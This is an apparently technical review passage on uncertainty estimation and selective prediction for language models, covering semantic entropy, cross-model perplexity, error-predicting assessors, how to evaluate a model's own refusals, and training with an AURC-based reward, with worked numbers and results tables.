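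Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, sort confidence scores into four groups:

- *Stated confidence.* The model writes down how sure it is. It tends to be overconfident.
- *Internal information.* The score uses the model's token probabilities or other internal values. A variant called P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true and takes the probability it gives to "true".
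- *Consistency.* The model answers several times, and the score measures how similar the answers are.
- *Semantic clustering.* The score groups the sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

The last method prevents differences in wording from counting as doubt. Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "Lyon" twice. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 1.03. Grouping the first two as one answer, given by eight of the ten samples, lowers it to 0.50. This lower figure is a form of *semantic entropy*.

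Kuan and colleagues compared five scores on three models that answer questions about sound. On a general test of audio understanding, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was right 71% of the time. Its area under the curve was 0.90 with semantic entropy, 0.89 with P(True), and 0.81 with an entropy based on the probabilities of whole answers. The answers were the same for every score, so the differences come only from how each score ranked them. On AQUA-Bench, which includes unanswerable questions, P(True) had the highest failure AUROC for two models and the lowest for the third.

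Kuan and colleagues use AURAC for the area that Xia and colleagues call AUARC. AURC still means the area under the error curve.

Sampling several answers takes a lot of computation. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, tested a score that takes less. It is based on the size of the network's raw scores for candidate tokens and can often be calculated before the answer is complete. With the model Qwen3.5-4B on CoQA, a question-answering test, it used 16 tokens per question and had an area of 0.603, compared with 196 tokens and 0.575 for semantic entropy. A small separate model given only the question reached 0.564 without generating any tokens.

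### Confidence from a second model

A model can give the same wrong answer with high probability every time, in which case neither its probabilities nor its samples reveal the error. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a second model, the verifier, to read each question and answer. The *cross-model perplexity* is high when the verifier gives the answer's tokens low probabilities. If it gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 1/0.1, or 10.

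The comparison of this score with the answering model's own entropy used 15 pairs of models on each of two benchmarks. The table gives base accuracies averaged over the 15 pairs.

| Benchmark | Base accuracy | Area, own entropy | Area, cross-model perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 43.3% | 53.1% | 60.4% |
| GSM8K, mathematics problems | 35.6% | 40.3% | 42.5% |

On MMLU, ranking by the model's own entropy raises average accuracy by 9.8 points over random rejection, and ranking with the second model raises it by 17.1. On GSM8K, the gains are 4.7 and 6.9 points. The 15 pairs provide less evidence than their number suggests, because only six different models supplied the answers on each benchmark.

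The method fails when the verifier makes the same mistakes as the answering model. On trivia questions with a supporting text, Qwen-7B checked the answers of Mistral-7B, and the two models had almost exactly the same accuracy. Cross-model perplexity detected failures with an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85.

The verifier was at least as accurate as the answering model in every pair. One MMLU pair used Qwen-7B, which is right 72% of the time, to check Qwen-0.5B, which is right 42% of the time. An MMLU answer is a single token, so the larger model could have answered the questions itself with about the same amount of computation. Checking makes more sense for long answers, which take much more computation to write than to read, but the gain from checking was smaller on GSM8K, where the answers are long. If the system has enough computation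 for the second model to solve the problem too, comparing the two final answers works much better on GSM8K. For pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points, this comparison had a mean failure AUROC of 0.90 on GSM8K, against 0.62 for cross-model perplexity.

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, used both models' answers. Two models answer, exchange their reasoning once and may change their minds. If they agree, with confidences c₁ and c₂, the combined confidence is

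c₁c₂ / [c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)]

Confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 from two models combine to 0.90. This is too high if the models share information or make the same mistakes, so Elahi and colleagues scale the combined evidence down by a constant factor. The correction improves calibration but doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUARC stays the same.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the method raised AUARC by 11.0 points over a single model when it took its confidences from token probabilities. Ordinary debate lowered AUARC by 1.6 points. Debate changes the answers as well as the confidences, so part of any change in AUARC may come from a change in accuracy.

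### Predicting errors before the model answers

PredictaBoard's assessors take only the question as input. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 12 of them for each of the 41 language models, combining four ways of turning text into numbers with three kinds of classifier. The training data for each assessor recorded which questions its model had answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Such a system can reject a question before the language model runs, and a persuasive wrong answer can't affect the assessor's prediction.

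PredictaBoard ranks the 492 pairs by coverage at error limits of 5%, 10% and 20%. Ranking them by how well the assessor predicts errors would favor a model that always fails, because its errors are perfectly predictable. To meet the 20% limit, a model with a base accuracy of 75% needs an RAI of only 6.7%, while a model at 50% needs 60%. A model that is right more than 80% of the time can answer every question and stay within that limit, even with a useless assessor. The ranking therefore depends heavily on accuracy, and the best pairs all used language models from the top quarter by accuracy.

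Most of the assessors did little better than chance, and the best had a failure AUROC of about 0.7, which helps explain why coverage fell sharply at the stricter limits. When Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the same assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a different set of reasoning tasks, coverage was even lower and different pairs performed best. The most accurate language model in the study was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so these coverage figures are out of date for the strongest current models.

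### Why ranking models by area mostly ranks their accuracy

Kuan and colleagues report base accuracies beside their areas under the curve, so readers can check how much a comparison between language models depends on accuracy. The table shows their results for P(True) on AQUA-Bench. The share of the possible gain is 1 minus the normalised AURC.

| Model | Base accuracy | Area | Area / base accuracy | Share of possible gain | Failure AUROC |
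|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 65% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 19% | 0.52 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 2.22 | 71% | 0.89 |

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scores twice as high as Audio Flamingo 3 by area, even though Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's confidence score is almost useless. Dividing by base accuracy puts Audio Flamingo 3 first, but its high RAI ceiling exaggerates its lead. Audio Flamingo 3 achieves only a slightly larger share of its possible gain than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

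Across the study's 18 combinations of three models and six benchmarks, the area for semantic entropy correlates much more strongly with base accuracy (0.97) than with failure AUROC (0.09). Without Audio Flamingo 3's extreme result on AQUA-Bench, the correlations are 0.93 and 0.69. Ranking quality does matter, but base accuracy alone could predict most of the order of the areas.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the area for their raw-score method on CoQA rises from about 0.49 with a small Gemma 4 model to 0.72 with a large one. The main results tables don't give the models' accuracies, so the increase could come from better answers, better ranking or both.

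### A model's own refusals

Everything above assumes that the model answers every question and an external threshold determines which answers to withhold. A language model may also decline by itself, for instance by replying that it doesn't know. This gives one coverage and one retained accuracy, so the result is a single point rather than a curve.

Suppose a model refuses 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 640 of the other 800 right. Its retained accuracy is 80% at a rejection rate of 20%. Its base accuracy, A(0), is unknown because nobody has seen how it would have answered the refused questions. If all those answers would have been wrong, A(0) is 64% and the RAI is +25%. If all of them would have been right, A(0) is 84% and the RAI is −4.8%. The same result could therefore come from refusals that raise accuracy or refusals that lower it.

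An evaluator can compare this point with another model's curve at 20% rejection. If the model also gives confidence scores for its answers, the evaluator can extend the point into a partial curve covering rejection rates above 20%. Starting that curve at zero rejection, as if the 800 answered questions were the whole test, would wrongly credit the model with a base accuracy of 80% and reward it for refusing difficult questions.

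The evaluator can get the missing answers by requiring the model to answer every question and recording separately whether it would decline. In Cacioli's test, each model gave an answer and then chose whether to keep or withdraw it. Requiring an answer may also change the model's answers to questions it answered without being required to, so the evaluator should check accuracy on those questions. Where the value of a refusal is known, a measure such as UtilityBench's can score the single point directly.

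Some replies that look like refusals are answers. The system in *Knowing When Not to Answer* checks scientific claims against evidence and can reply that there is not enough information, which is correct when the evidence is insufficient. Separately, the system withholds any conclusion, including "not enough information", if its confidence is below a threshold. An evaluator who counted every "not enough information" as a rejection would treat some correct answers as missing and overlook some wrong ones.

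### Training a model to rank its answers

Ordinary training for accuracy does not reward a language model for being less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* compares three ways of rewarding a model that states a confidence after each answer. The first rewards only right answers. The second also penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which encourages calibration. The third, the paper's own, is based on the AURC weights and is computed by ranking 1,536 answers at a time.

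The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B when trained and tested on questions that require several pieces of evidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Reward | AURC | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.60 | 46.0% | 37.8% | 0.57 |
| Right answers | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.56 |
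| Right answers and calibration | 0.51 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.05 |
| AURC weights | 0.44 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.24 |

The calibration reward produced by far the best calibration, but the AURC reward produced the most useful curve. The curve's advantage probably comes mostly from better ranking, because the three trained models had similar error rates at full coverage. On questions from other fields, training only for right answers worsened AURC from 0.44 to 0.47, while training with the AURC reward improved it to 0.41.

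The paper also compares the three trained models' confidence on only the questions that all three got right or all three got wrong, so that their accuracy is the same. With the AURC reward, mean confidence was 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones. With the calibration reward, the means were 0.45 and 0.39. The difference between these gaps is weaker evidence about ranking than it looks, because a model can have a small gap and still give every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one. Failure AUROC on the same questions would have been a better test.

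On a harder test, a medical exam, the trained models were right on 57% to 59% of the questions. The researchers chose a threshold for each model intended to give 75% accuracy. The model that had learned only from right answers couldn't reach that target at any threshold. The model with the calibration reward answered 1.4% of the test questions and got 72.2% of those right. The one with the AURC reward answered 3.0% and got 78.9% of those right.

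These percentages are 13 right answers out of 18 and 30 out of 38. A 95% interval for the second runs from roughly 63% to 90%, so the test doesn't show that the model's true accuracy meets the target. Its threshold was already a stated confidence of 1.0, so no stricter setting was available. A model with the same overall accuracy could have answered about three quarters of the exam at 75% accuracy if it had ranked all its right answers above its wrong ones.
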